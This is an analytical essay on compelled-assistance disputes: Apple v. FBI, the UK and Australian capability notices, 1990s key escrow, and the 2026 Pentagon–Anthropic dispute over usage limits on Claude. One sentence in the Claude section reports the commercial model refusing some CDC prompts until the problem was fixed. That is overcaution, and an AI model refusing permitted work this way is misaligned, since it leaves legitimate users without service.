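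Polls that described AI surveillance differently got different answers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, found that 45% supported the military's use of AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it. But only 24% of ARI's respondents would let the government use AI to "continuously track and analyze" Americans' communications and movements, and 62% would not.

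No version of the question in the table produced a majority for unrestricted government use. Polls on Apple in 2016 were less consistent. But these opinions may be shallow, since 56% of respondents in the ITIF survey had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

Inspection of models is much more popular. A July survey found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). In a later poll, a large majority favored making companies meet independent safety benchmarks (Claims Journal, 2026, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*). People can, without contradiction, want the government to test a model but not to use it without limits.

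There seem to be no public data on the need for access to AI models that match even the Wiretap Report. Useful data would show which tasks a model refused or a contract ruled out, whether another company's model could have done them, and what consequences the delay had. Refusals would be fairly easy to count, because the company hosting a model can log them. The logs would omit work that officials never attempted because the contract forbade it, much as the courts' figures omit wiretaps that agents never sought.

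## Orders to open phones and messages, 2016 to 2026

The American dispute over whether a company must help open locked phones peaked over a single phone, although the FBI complained of thousands. By then governments had mostly stopped asking for spare keys to all encrypted data and had turned to compelled assistance, a legal order that makes a company help the state, sometimes by building something new. The United States tried this under a 1789 statute, while Britain and Australia wrote new laws.

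### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. A judge quickly issued a warrant to search an iPhone that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used. The warrant alone did little to help the FBI, because the phone had a passcode and could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On February 16, 2016, prosecutors asked a federal court to make Apple help, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order the same day without having heard from Apple, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*.

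Under the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*, the company's help had to do three things:

- bypass or disable the auto-erase function;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically;
- stop the phone's software from adding any delay between guesses.

The FBI could not do this itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature. The order suggested that Apple write and sign a file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the stored data unchanged. Apple would code the file with the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while agents submitted passcode guesses remotely.

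The three functions together would have come close to opening the phone, although the order did not tell Apple to decrypt anything. An iPhone's hardware takes about 80 milliseconds to check a passcode. At that speed, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes and all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours.

Prosecutors relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work. Their best precedent was a 1977 Supreme Court decision upholding an order that required a telephone company to help install a device to record dialed numbers. But the telephone company already used such devices, while Apple would have had to write new software.

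Apple publicly refused. Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software a back door and compared it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. In court, the company estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016). It said it would need a permanent "hacking" department if more demands followed. Apple also argued that Congress had already decided which companies must assist the police. In the law firm Weintraub's summary of the argument, the 1994 wiretap law specifically excludes providers like Apple. The company also raised defenses under the First and Fifth Amendments (Motherboard's *Here's Apple's Legal Response to the FBI*). The government wanted to make Apple's engineers write code, and the First Amendment claim built on the idea from the *Bernstein* and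 *Junger* cases that code is speech.

The Justice Department denied that it was asking for a back door to every iPhone (*US escalates fight with Apple over iPhone in attacks probe* (2016)). It had the better argument about the file itself, which would have been useless on anyone else's phone because a thief could not change the identifier without invalidating Apple's signature. Apple's argument was stronger on what would come next, since the prosecutors' reasoning did not depend on terrorism or on this particular phone, and they were already using the same statute elsewhere.

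### The contrary ruling in New York

In one of those other cases, agents had seized the iPhone of a drug suspect, Jun Feng, in Queens in 2014. The phone ran older software, and Apple already had a way to bypass the passcode. The company had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times. It offered to unlock Feng's if a court ordered it to, and supplied wording for the order.

Magistrate Judge James Orenstein would not sign the order until he had heard from Apple, and the company then changed its position and objected. By February 2016 Apple was resisting about a dozen such requests around the country. Feng had meanwhile pleaded guilty, but the government still wanted the phone opened.

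Orenstein (2016) ruled for Apple on February 29 in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. The All Writs Act requires an order to be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law." The government read this to allow any order that no statute forbids. Orenstein replied that the Act fills gaps Congress overlooked, and that this was not such a gap because Congress had considered legislation with the same effect and had not adopted it. He doubted that the Act would be constitutional if it let courts grant what legislators had declined to enact.

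Orenstein would have refused even if the Act did apply. He considered three factors from the 1977 decision: how closely the company was connected to the crime, how heavy the burden on it would be, and whether its help was necessary. He found that none of them justified forcing Apple to help.

His reading of congressional silence is open to challenge, since legislators fail to pass bills for many reasons and their inaction is not a prohibition. But if Apple could refuse to use a tool it already had, it had a stronger case for refusing to write a new one. Pym was free to ignore the opinion, however, because a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

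### How both cases ended

On March 21, the day before Pym was due to hear both sides, the government asked her to postpone because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone. A week later it told her it had the data, and on March 29 she vacated her order. The FBI had paid another company to open the phone (Washington Examiner's *FBI miscommunication resulted in delay in accessing San Bernardino shooters iPhone*). The government had appealed Orenstein's ruling, but on April 22 it told the court that somebody had supplied the passcode to Feng's phone (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*).

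The FBI's director had told Congress that the bureau needed Apple's help. Two years later, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that the testimony was accurate when given. But one FBI unit knew of a vendor whose technique was 90% complete, as Fortune (2018) reported, and the vendor finished it by March 16 after the unit asked it to hurry. That was 29 days after Pym's order, about as long as Apple's upper estimate for writing the software.

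Amy Hess, the official who had said agents skip wiretaps when they expect encryption, told the inquiry that the bureau saw the phone as "the poster child case" for its wider struggle. The Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018) reports that the head of the cryptographic unit was frustrated that the vendor's success ended the lawsuit. This strongly suggests that at least one part of the FBI wanted the precedent more than it wanted access to the phone. The phone turned out to hold only information about Farook's work. No appeals court ruled on whether the All Writs Act can make a company write software to defeat its own security.

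### Australia's three kinds of notice

Australia did what Orenstein said the United States had not done, and legislated. Its Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 covers almost any company that provides communications services or devices to people in Australia, wherever it is based. It created three instruments:

- A technical assistance request is voluntary. A company that agrees gets protection from civil lawsuits.
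- A technical assistance notice compels a company to give help that it is already capable of giving.
- A technical capability notice compels it to build a new capability. Only the attorney-general can issue one, with the communications minister's approval.

In these terms, Feng's older phone would have called for an assistance notice and Farook's for a capability notice.

None of the three may make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from repairing one. The Act defines a systemic weakness as one that affects "a whole class of technology," but exempts a weakness that a company introduces selectively into devices connected with a particular person. The Act also forbids anything likely to jeopardize the security of other people's information.

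It is unclear whether these limits would have protected Apple in 2016. Software that runs on one identified phone looks like the selective weakness the Act permits. Apple would reply that creating and keeping such software endangers everyone else. GCHQ's proposal for a silent participant raises the same difficulty, because the definition is unclear on whether to judge a weakness by where the company uses it or where it could be used.

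Agencies did not use their compulsory powers at first. Official reports list seven voluntary requests from police up to June 2019 and eleven in the following year, with no compulsory notices of either kind. Companies may have been willing to help, or they may have complied because a notice could follow a refusal. The count is incomplete because the domestic intelligence agency reports its figures in secret and anyone who reveals a notice without permission risks up to five years in prison.

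James Renwick, the independent reviewer of Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that a body outside the agencies approve the compulsory notices. He argued that the people who want access should not also decide whether a demand for it is reasonable. A court would normally settle what "systemic weakness" means in a dispute over a notice, but nobody has a reason to sue over a voluntary request.

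### Britain's notices to Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can also give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice authorizes no surveillance by itself. It requires the company to develop and maintain the ability to carry out later warrants, which can include removing encryption the company applied. The company can ask for a review and ultimately appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. It must not reveal that the notice exists unless the Home Secretary agrees.

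The *Washington Post* reported in February 2025 that the government had served its notice on Apple that January. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud setting. Normally Apple holds the keys to a customer's iCloud backups and can hand over the contents under a warrant. With the setting on, the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other data stay on the customer's devices.

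Court papers describe the notice as covering customers anywhere in the world and several categories of backed-up data, and as requiring Apple to remove protection where "reasonably practicable," according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

Apple withdrew the setting from Britain that February and challenged the notice. As of November 21, 2026, new British customers still could not turn it on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users, who will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026)). Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That is plausible for British accounts, because without the setting Apple holds the keys again.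 But withdrawing it in Britain would not have satisfied a demand for access to customers' accounts elsewhere.

#### American pressure and a second notice

The Home Office first asked the tribunal to leave any mention of the hearing off its public list. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) refused, calling an entirely secret hearing a "truly extraordinary step". In April 2025 they also let the public learn who the parties were and what the case was about. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals brought their own claim.

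By then the United States had objected. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, wrote that forcing Apple to create a back door to Americans' data would be an "egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump said he had told the British "you can't do this," and compared the demand to something one hears about in China. On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand.

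Six weeks later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to *Computer Weekly*, it covered only British users. Two senior British figures told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to back down. American pressure seems to have protected Americans but not Apple's British customers. On October 6 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim, with the agreement of both sides, because of a "change in circumstances." It had not ruled on whether the first notice was lawful.

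#### The tribunal confirms a notice

Apple filed a second claim in July 2026, which Liberty (2026) learned of from a tribunal order. Apple argues that the Act does not let ministers regulate the security features it offers customers. It also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its purpose requires.

The government still would not say whether any notice existed. In February the information regulator, the ICO, had upheld the government's refusal to tell a member of the public, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026). Ministers have a real argument for saying nothing in every case, because if they denied only the false reports, their silence would confirm the true ones.

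But officials had apparently already disclosed the order, as *The Times* had cited Home Office sources confirming it. According to a letter from two American legislators quoted in the tribunal's judgment (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026), the government had also let Apple brief the US attorney general and vice president while forbidding it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The Home Office said it had investigated the leaks and identified no government source, but it gave no details. It also offered no assessment that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes.

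On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary "has given Apple a technical capability notice." The judges inferred that the government had authorized the press briefings, and held that it had not shown that confirmation would damage national security (Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). Keenan and Basri say that no court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance-related order publicly against the government's wishes.

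A government spokesperson then openly defended the notice, saying that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home or car and that the online world is no different. The spokesperson added that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so." That is the government's best argument, and it is accurate for customers with ordinary iCloud protection. For customers with Advanced Data Protection, Apple no longer has that ability and would have to regain it. Unlike a search warrant for a house, which affects only that house, the notice led Apple to remove a security feature from a whole country.

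As of early December 2026, the contents of the notice remain secret because the tribunal accepted that publishing them in full would harm national security. Both sides expect a hearing, partly in private, in the first half of 2027 on whether the notice is lawful.

### Scanning in Europe and lawful access in Canada

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed that a court or independent authority could order a provider to scan messages across its whole service, not just a suspect's, for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming. An order could cover end-to-end encrypted services, which would in practice require client-side scanning, with the weaknesses that engineers have described. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude encrypted messages and limit the orders to suspects. Two years later the national governments dropped compulsory scanning from their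 position and proposed letting companies keep scanning voluntarily.

The proposal would also require companies to reduce the risk of abuse on their services, and critics fear that regulators could use this duty to push reluctant companies into scanning. At the start of December 2026, the governments and Parliament had not yet agreed on a text.

In June 2025, Canada's government put its demand for access near the end of a border-security bill, C-2. The bill would have let a minister secretly order an electronic service provider to develop and maintain the means for authorized access. A company would not have had to introduce a "systemic vulnerability," but the bill did not define the term. After strong opposition, the government put its border and immigration measures, but not the access powers, into another bill that October. It brought the access powers back in March 2026 in a separate bill,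 C-22. As introduced, C-22 defined a systemic vulnerability and required the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, to approve the minister's orders.

### Secret orders, new capabilities and unfinished cases

Apart from the one involving the older phone in New York, each of these demands requires a company to create or restore a means of access. In the 1990s the US government designed an access system and tried to get companies to adopt it. Under the newer laws the state names the result it wants and leaves the design to the company. This answers the old complaint that officials never produce a workable plan, but only by shifting that work to the company. It also makes outside review harder, because engineers can't test a system whose existence is secret.

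Orders are normally secret in Britain and Australia, and would have been under Canada's first bill. The San Bernardino order was public because prosecutors wanted a public fight over a terrorist's phone. Dozens of companies and experts joined that case because they could read the order. Few outsiders could have helped Apple as much in London, where the government at first tried to hide the existence of the case.

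The lawsuits also tend to stop before anyone wins. One ended when a vendor hacked the phone, another when investigators got the passcode, and the third when the government replaced its notice. New export rules had similarly overtaken Bernstein's case in 2000. This can happen without anyone planning it, because courts generally avoid deciding disputes that no longer matter, and investigators who get into a phone no longer need a court order. But the government usually controls the event that ends the case. It can buy a tool, rewrite a notice or drop a demand when a ruling looks risky, while a company under an order can only comply or keep fighting.

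One case, *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), did reach a judgment on the main question. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decrypt the chats of six suspects, and Telegram replied that it could not do so without weakening encryption for everyone. A Telegram user challenged the order at the European Court of Human Rights. The court held that a legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because it risked forcing providers to weaken the protection of all their users. Russia had left the convention system by then, so the ruling changed little there. Britain is still a member, and its courts must take the decision into account. Russian law gave the security service far more direct access with far weaker supervision, and the British notice to Apple concerns stored backups. The Home Office can use these differences to argue that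 the ruling does not cover its notice, but the court's reasoning about weakening everyone's protection does not depend on which state gives the order.

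## Explanations of how the encryption disputes ended

Before anyone served orders on Apple or Telegram, the US government tried and abandoned a more ambitious plan to require spare keys for encryption in general. Participants still disagree about why it gave up, and some of the disagreement comes from treating two decisions as one. In September 1998 the Clinton administration stopped making exporters of 56-bit products promise key recovery, which in practice ended the push for key escrow. A year later it announced that companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length. Events in 1999 can therefore help explain only the second decision.

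The table sorts the usual explanations by date. The dates come mostly from Kehl and colleagues and from the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, a January 2001 history of the debate in Congress.

| Proposed cause | Before September 1998 | September 1998 to September 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Blaze's finding (1994); experts' report on key recovery (1997) | |
| Public knowledge of cryptography | PGP (1991); survey finds 656 foreign products (1997) | New survey finds more than 800 (June 1999) |
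| Refusal by other governments | OECD and European Commission papers (1997) | Canada, France and Germany relax their own rules |
| Fear of lost foreign sales | Over 100 companies and groups form a lobby (March 1998) | Export advisers urge a 128-bit limit (August 1999) |
| Court challenges | Bernstein wins in the district court (1996–97) | Bernstein wins on appeal (May 1999) |
| Congress | SAFE bill introduced (1996) | Five committees approve versions of it (by July 1999) |

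### The advice of 1996

Congress had asked the National Research Council for independent advice well before either decision. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the resulting study, coined the term "exceptional access". Thirteen of the committee's sixteen members had security clearances, and those thirteen concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without seeing classified material.

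The committee said that no law should bar any form of encryption inside the United States. It wanted export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated," with 56-bit products easy to export. It would have allowed exports of stronger products to approved companies that agreed to provide decrypted data in response to lawful requests.

The committee advised against promoting escrow aggressively, because nobody had run such a system on a large scale or shown that it would solve the most serious problems the police faced. It said the government could try escrow on its own communications first, and should meanwhile develop new technical tools for police and intelligence agencies. The committee thought these tools were almost certain to achieve more than pushing escrow on "a resistant market."

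Kehl and colleagues describe these conclusions as "overwhelmingly pro-encryption," a description that fits the first recommendation better than the rest. The committee also wanted mobile calls encrypted only between the handset and the network, which would stop casual eavesdroppers but leave police wiretaps working. It said one advantage was that fewer people would then want end-to-end devices.

The administration did not take the committee's advice at first. A few months later, it tied 56-bit exports to key recovery. But its 1999 policy closely resembled the committee's recommendations, with looser export controls and a new technical center for the FBI.

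### Industry and the foreign market

*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study by Jarvis and Martin from Royal Holloway, University of London, is the most systematic attempt to weigh the causes. They asked 55 people for interviews, and eleven agreed. Jarvis and Martin concluded that the deciding factor was industry's argument that American companies would lose their foreign customers under key escrow.

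Their strongest evidence comes from Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption from 1993 to 1997. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Steinberg named him as one of two staff members who had made the new policy possible. McConnell told Jarvis and Martin that industry was "the strongest voice and the biggest factor." He said officials also heard the privacy arguments but found the commercial ones easier to take in. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, saw no single cause. He said everybody understood that key escrow would fail if the companies didn't want it to work.

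Industry argued that foreign buyers would not choose a product that gave the US government access to its keys if they could get an equivalent that did not. A 1993 survey by a software trade association found 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. But the number of products is weak evidence of sales, and defenders of the controls replied that few people used the foreign ones. A 1998 forecast estimated the cost to the US economy by 2002 only very roughly, at between $35 billion and $96 billion.

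Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer until 1994, recalls that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that it would lose sales. He thinks a company might have sold escrowed products in Turkey, for example, by keeping the keys there under Turkish court orders. Jim Dempsey, who worked for a digital-rights group, said the argument became almost impossible to dislodge, whether or not it was true. The interviews are good evidence that the fear of lost sales influenced officials, but they don't show that the sales would have been lost.

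Other governments made the fear more credible. If every rich country had required escrow, American companies would have had few rivals selling products without it. The administration therefore asked the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, to endorse escrow. The OECD's 1997 guidelines say that national policies "may allow lawful access" to keys or plaintext. Kehl and colleagues say the guidelines turned into a statement against escrow, but the Congressional Research Service more accurately says that the OECD neither endorsed nor rejected access. Even without a rejection, this was a setback for the American plan, which depended on other countries joining. The European Commission was openly hostile in October 1997. McConnell remembers a general feeling in government by late 1997 that it was too late to hold American industry back.

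The companies were not fully united. Eleven of them formed a Key Recovery Alliance in October 1996, and it grew to more than fifty members. Key recovery brought better export terms, and Jarvis and Martin could not establish how many members meant to deliver it. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined the alliance, but within a year he wrote in *The New York Times* that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

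The study has weaknesses. Its interviewees were recalling events more than twenty years old, and they included Bidzos and a former industry lobbyist but no FBI official or member of Congress. One dissenter, Richard George, the retired NSA cryptographer who defends Dual EC, did not think industry was a big influence and called the court rulings the main cause. Jarvis and Martin doubt that his job let him see the lobbying. They are probably right, but the same doubt applies to Baker, who had left the government years before the policy ended.

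### Technical failure and public knowledge

Kehl and colleagues give more credit to campaigners and engineers. They describe a coalition of privacy groups, companies and cryptographers, a petition with over 50,000 signatures, and an official request for comments that drew 320 replies, two of them favorable. They call Blaze's finding "the final death blow" for Clipper. They also use this history to argue against the FBI's 2015 demands, and they thank Blaze and other participants in the dispute for comments on a draft.

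Blaze's finding may have ended the Clipper chip, but the administration kept promoting key recovery for four more years. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even if Clipper's design had been sound. He cites both the danger of storing keys and the market, since Clipper required expensive hardware for a job that software could do at almost no extra cost.

The timing fits the experts' 1997 report on key recovery better. Dempsey, whose organization coordinated the report, says it stopped officials from telling the public to trust them. Jarvis and Martin think the technical arguments had a minor effect at most, because officials were probably asking whether the risk was worth taking, not whether it existed. They seem to underrate the report a little, since it gave companies a reason to refuse that did not depend on their profits.

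Public knowledge of cryptography mattered mostly because it let foreign companies build competing products. It mattered less that amateurs could write their own encryption software. PGP was so hard to use that McConnell called it "background noise," and according to Baker, the NSA expected amateurs and small companies to make mistakes it could exploit.

### Congress and the courts in 1999

Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill in March 1996. It would have barred the government from requiring key escrow and removed most export limits. By 1999 it had 257 co-sponsors in the 435-seat House, enough to pass it but 33 short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto the administration had threatened.

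In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005), Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau give the SAFE bill a large role. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems. In their account, SAFE was on its way to a vote when the administration announced rules with a similar effect. By changing the regulations itself, the administration avoided a law that would have taken the decision away from it.

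The timing partly supports them. McCullagh (1999) pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about encryption in July 1999. The last committees reported the bill on July 23, eight weeks before the announcement. But exactly a year before the announcement, Vice President Al Gore had promised to review the policy within a year, so the date alone proves little. The five committees had also produced conflicting versions of the bill, two of which would have strengthened the president's control over exports. SAFE is probably a better explanation for how far the administration went than for when it acted.

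At the White House briefing, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, denied that companies had forced the change and said the Defense Department had written the first draft. He had an obvious motive to say so, since a news report had just accused the White House of abandoning national security. Still, some of the security establishment did have reasons to want the change. Reinsch later said it was better for foreigners to buy an American product that the government knew about than an Israeli or Russian one it didn't.

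Diffie and Landau add that the intelligence agencies had lost enthusiasm for controls. Officials had justified the controls in public by talking about criminals, so the proposals increasingly provided what police wanted, which was court-ordered access to particular suspects' messages, whereas the NSA wanted to collect messages broadly and in secret. The armed forces hoped to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, which had to be secure. Diffie and Landau also mention that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. That is plausible, but they cite no evidence that it affected the decision.

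The courts probably had little to do with the end of key escrow. McConnell says the policy papers sent to senior officials and the president never mentioned the lawsuits as relevant. The courts more plausibly influenced the 2000 rule, which treated published source code leniently. An earlier draft had not, and the lenient treatment covered much of what Bernstein wanted to do. Diffie and Landau think the government feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the export controls.

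The foreign market is the best-supported explanation for the end of key escrow, and it was persuasive partly because other governments refused escrow. Any explanation of the 1999 export decision must also include Congress. Privacy campaigners mattered most as allies of the companies. Baker thinks Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win when they work together, and that the groups alone are far less formidable.

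### What the government kept

Kehl and colleagues say that industry and civil-liberties advocates got virtually everything they had asked for. That is nearly right about encryption itself, since Americans could make, use and sell strong products without having to give anyone a copy of the keys. But no new law or final court ruling guaranteed this freedom, so a later administration could change the rules. In *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules*, published on the day of the announcement, the ACLU predicted that the fight in Congress would shift from commerce to privacy.

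The government also kept some export controls, including the requirement that companies file reports after a sale. A reporter asked Hamre why officials cared where a product went after it left the country. He answered that the information would help them develop tools "to stay ahead of the problem."

The government had already won something larger with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which made telephone carriers install the wiretap systems that Salt Typhoon later entered. Under the act, a carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. According to the bill's legislative history, carriers may offer encryption they cannot undo.

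Diffie and Landau call CALEA a major victory for the government, while Kehl and colleagues call its encryption clause a key win for the government's opponents. In 1994 the government gained more from the compromise, because hardly any calls were encrypted. The clause became more valuable as encryption spread. In 2005 regulators extended CALEA's requirements to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

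### Access without a spare key

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had also been secretly working against encryption. One program, Bullrun, combined codebreaking with pressure on technology companies and covert influence over standards. Jarvis and Martin quote its aim to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems." Dual EC is the best-known suspected example of such a vulnerability.

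A British intelligence document from 2010 described an aggressive NSA effort against internet encryption "for the past decade," which puts its start at about the time the export rules were loosened. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument. This fits Hamre's remarks in 1999 that the new policy would require a significant research program and that he could not discuss parts of the budget. But the NSA had always broken codes, and no published document shows that the decision to loosen the export rules led to a decision to invest more in covert methods.

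Another leaked program, PRISM, had collected email, chats, photos and files from large internet companies since 2007. The first press reports said the NSA had direct access to the companies' systems, but Google and Apple denied this. With or without direct access, the agency had less need to break encryption.

Police found substitutes for exceptional access, including lawful hacking, in which investigators with legal authority use a flaw in a device or program to get at its contents. They can copy messages before the device encrypts them or after it decrypts them. At the 1999 briefing, Reno presented an FBI technical center as the answer to stronger encryption and said industry had suggested it. The administration asked Congress for $80 million over four years for the center, and for a law to keep investigators' methods secret in court. Nobody introduced the bill in that Congress.

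Secrecy remained a problem. In 2017 federal prosecutors dropped a child-pornography case in Washington State rather than reveal how the FBI had hacked the defendant's computer. Hacking also puts other people at risk, because a flaw that investigators keep secret stays unrepaired and criminals may find it.

Metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where, is often available even when the messages are encrypted. Diffie and Landau thought it had been more useful against terrorists than wiretapping. Their examples include al Qaeda members whom investigators caught by tracing supposedly anonymous mobile phones. Cloud backups, such as those in ordinary iCloud accounts, give police another source.

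Blaze argued in 2011 that encryption is very good at preventing bulk interception but does little to stop investigators who have chosen a target. The first claim has held up better than the second, since more than a quarter of American wiretaps in 2025 were encrypted and police failed to decrypt them. Still, he identified what civil liberty gained in the 1990s, and the people who benefited most were those the government has no particular reason to watch. Escrow would have let investigators open one more person's messages with little extra money or effort, while hacking usually takes both for each new target.

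### Conditions that favored companies and users

The evidence from the 1990s suggests six conditions to look for in another dispute:

- **A foreign alternative.** Customers can buy or download a comparable product from someone the government does not control. Sales figures are a better test than a count of products.
- **A cost to large companies.** Complying would lose them customers, and they oppose the demand in public and in their lobbying. Signing up for a voluntary scheme is weak evidence of support.
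- **A need for cooperation.** The government has no law or contract that lets it impose the demand on an unwilling company.
- **No common front abroad.** Allied governments have not adopted the same requirement in their own laws or policies.
- **A rival bill.** A majority of legislators openly supports a bill that would limit the government's power.
- **A substitute for the state.** Agencies can get much of what they want in another way, and have a budget for it.

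## The court record of the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Claude

In the 1990s the US government had no law that would force a company to build key escrow, but in February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told Anthropic that he had two laws he could use against it. Hegseth wanted his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to be free to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not allow two uses.

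Two courts have since reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In September, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. Most of the facts below come from Lin's ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and most of them were undisputed.

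### What the Pentagon already had

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Claude Gov had fewer limits than the commercial version. A monitor recorded risk scores for prompts, which Anthropic could not see, and there was no filter that could block a request. The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

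Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions, and it could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do. Hegseth was therefore demanding a different contract, whereas the FBI had wanted Apple to write new software. The only barriers to the prohibited uses were the contract and any tendency to refuse that the model had acquired in training. Such refusals could matter, as in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

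### The two refusals

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would have to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December to March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

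On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. Better models and more testing might eventually resolve that objection. His objection to surveillance was harder to meet because it was partly about the law. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out what the company feared. Anthropic also said that giving up the two limits would contradict its founding values.

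Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But Michael later described a December 4 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time" for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, though an officer who might have to make that call during an attack could reasonably see it as a veto.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act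 to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

Lin later found the two threats hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic could be both, because an unreliable supplier is dangerous when the government depends on it. But officials who seriously expected a company to sabotage its product would hardly want to force it to keep delivering.

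### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. It mainly lets the president require companies to accept orders needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

The government could most easily have used this power to keep receiving Claude Gov on the existing terms, ahead of Anthropic's other customers, but it already had Claude Gov on those terms.

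It is much less clear that the Act could have removed the two restrictions. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders generally allow a company to reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were such terms, since every version of its Pentagon policy had included them. The government could have replied that it was ordering a product Anthropic already made, and that a supplier cannot use its standard contract to defeat a law meant to override the supplier's preferences. Because the restrictions were purely contractual, Anthropic could have obeyed the order without changing the model.

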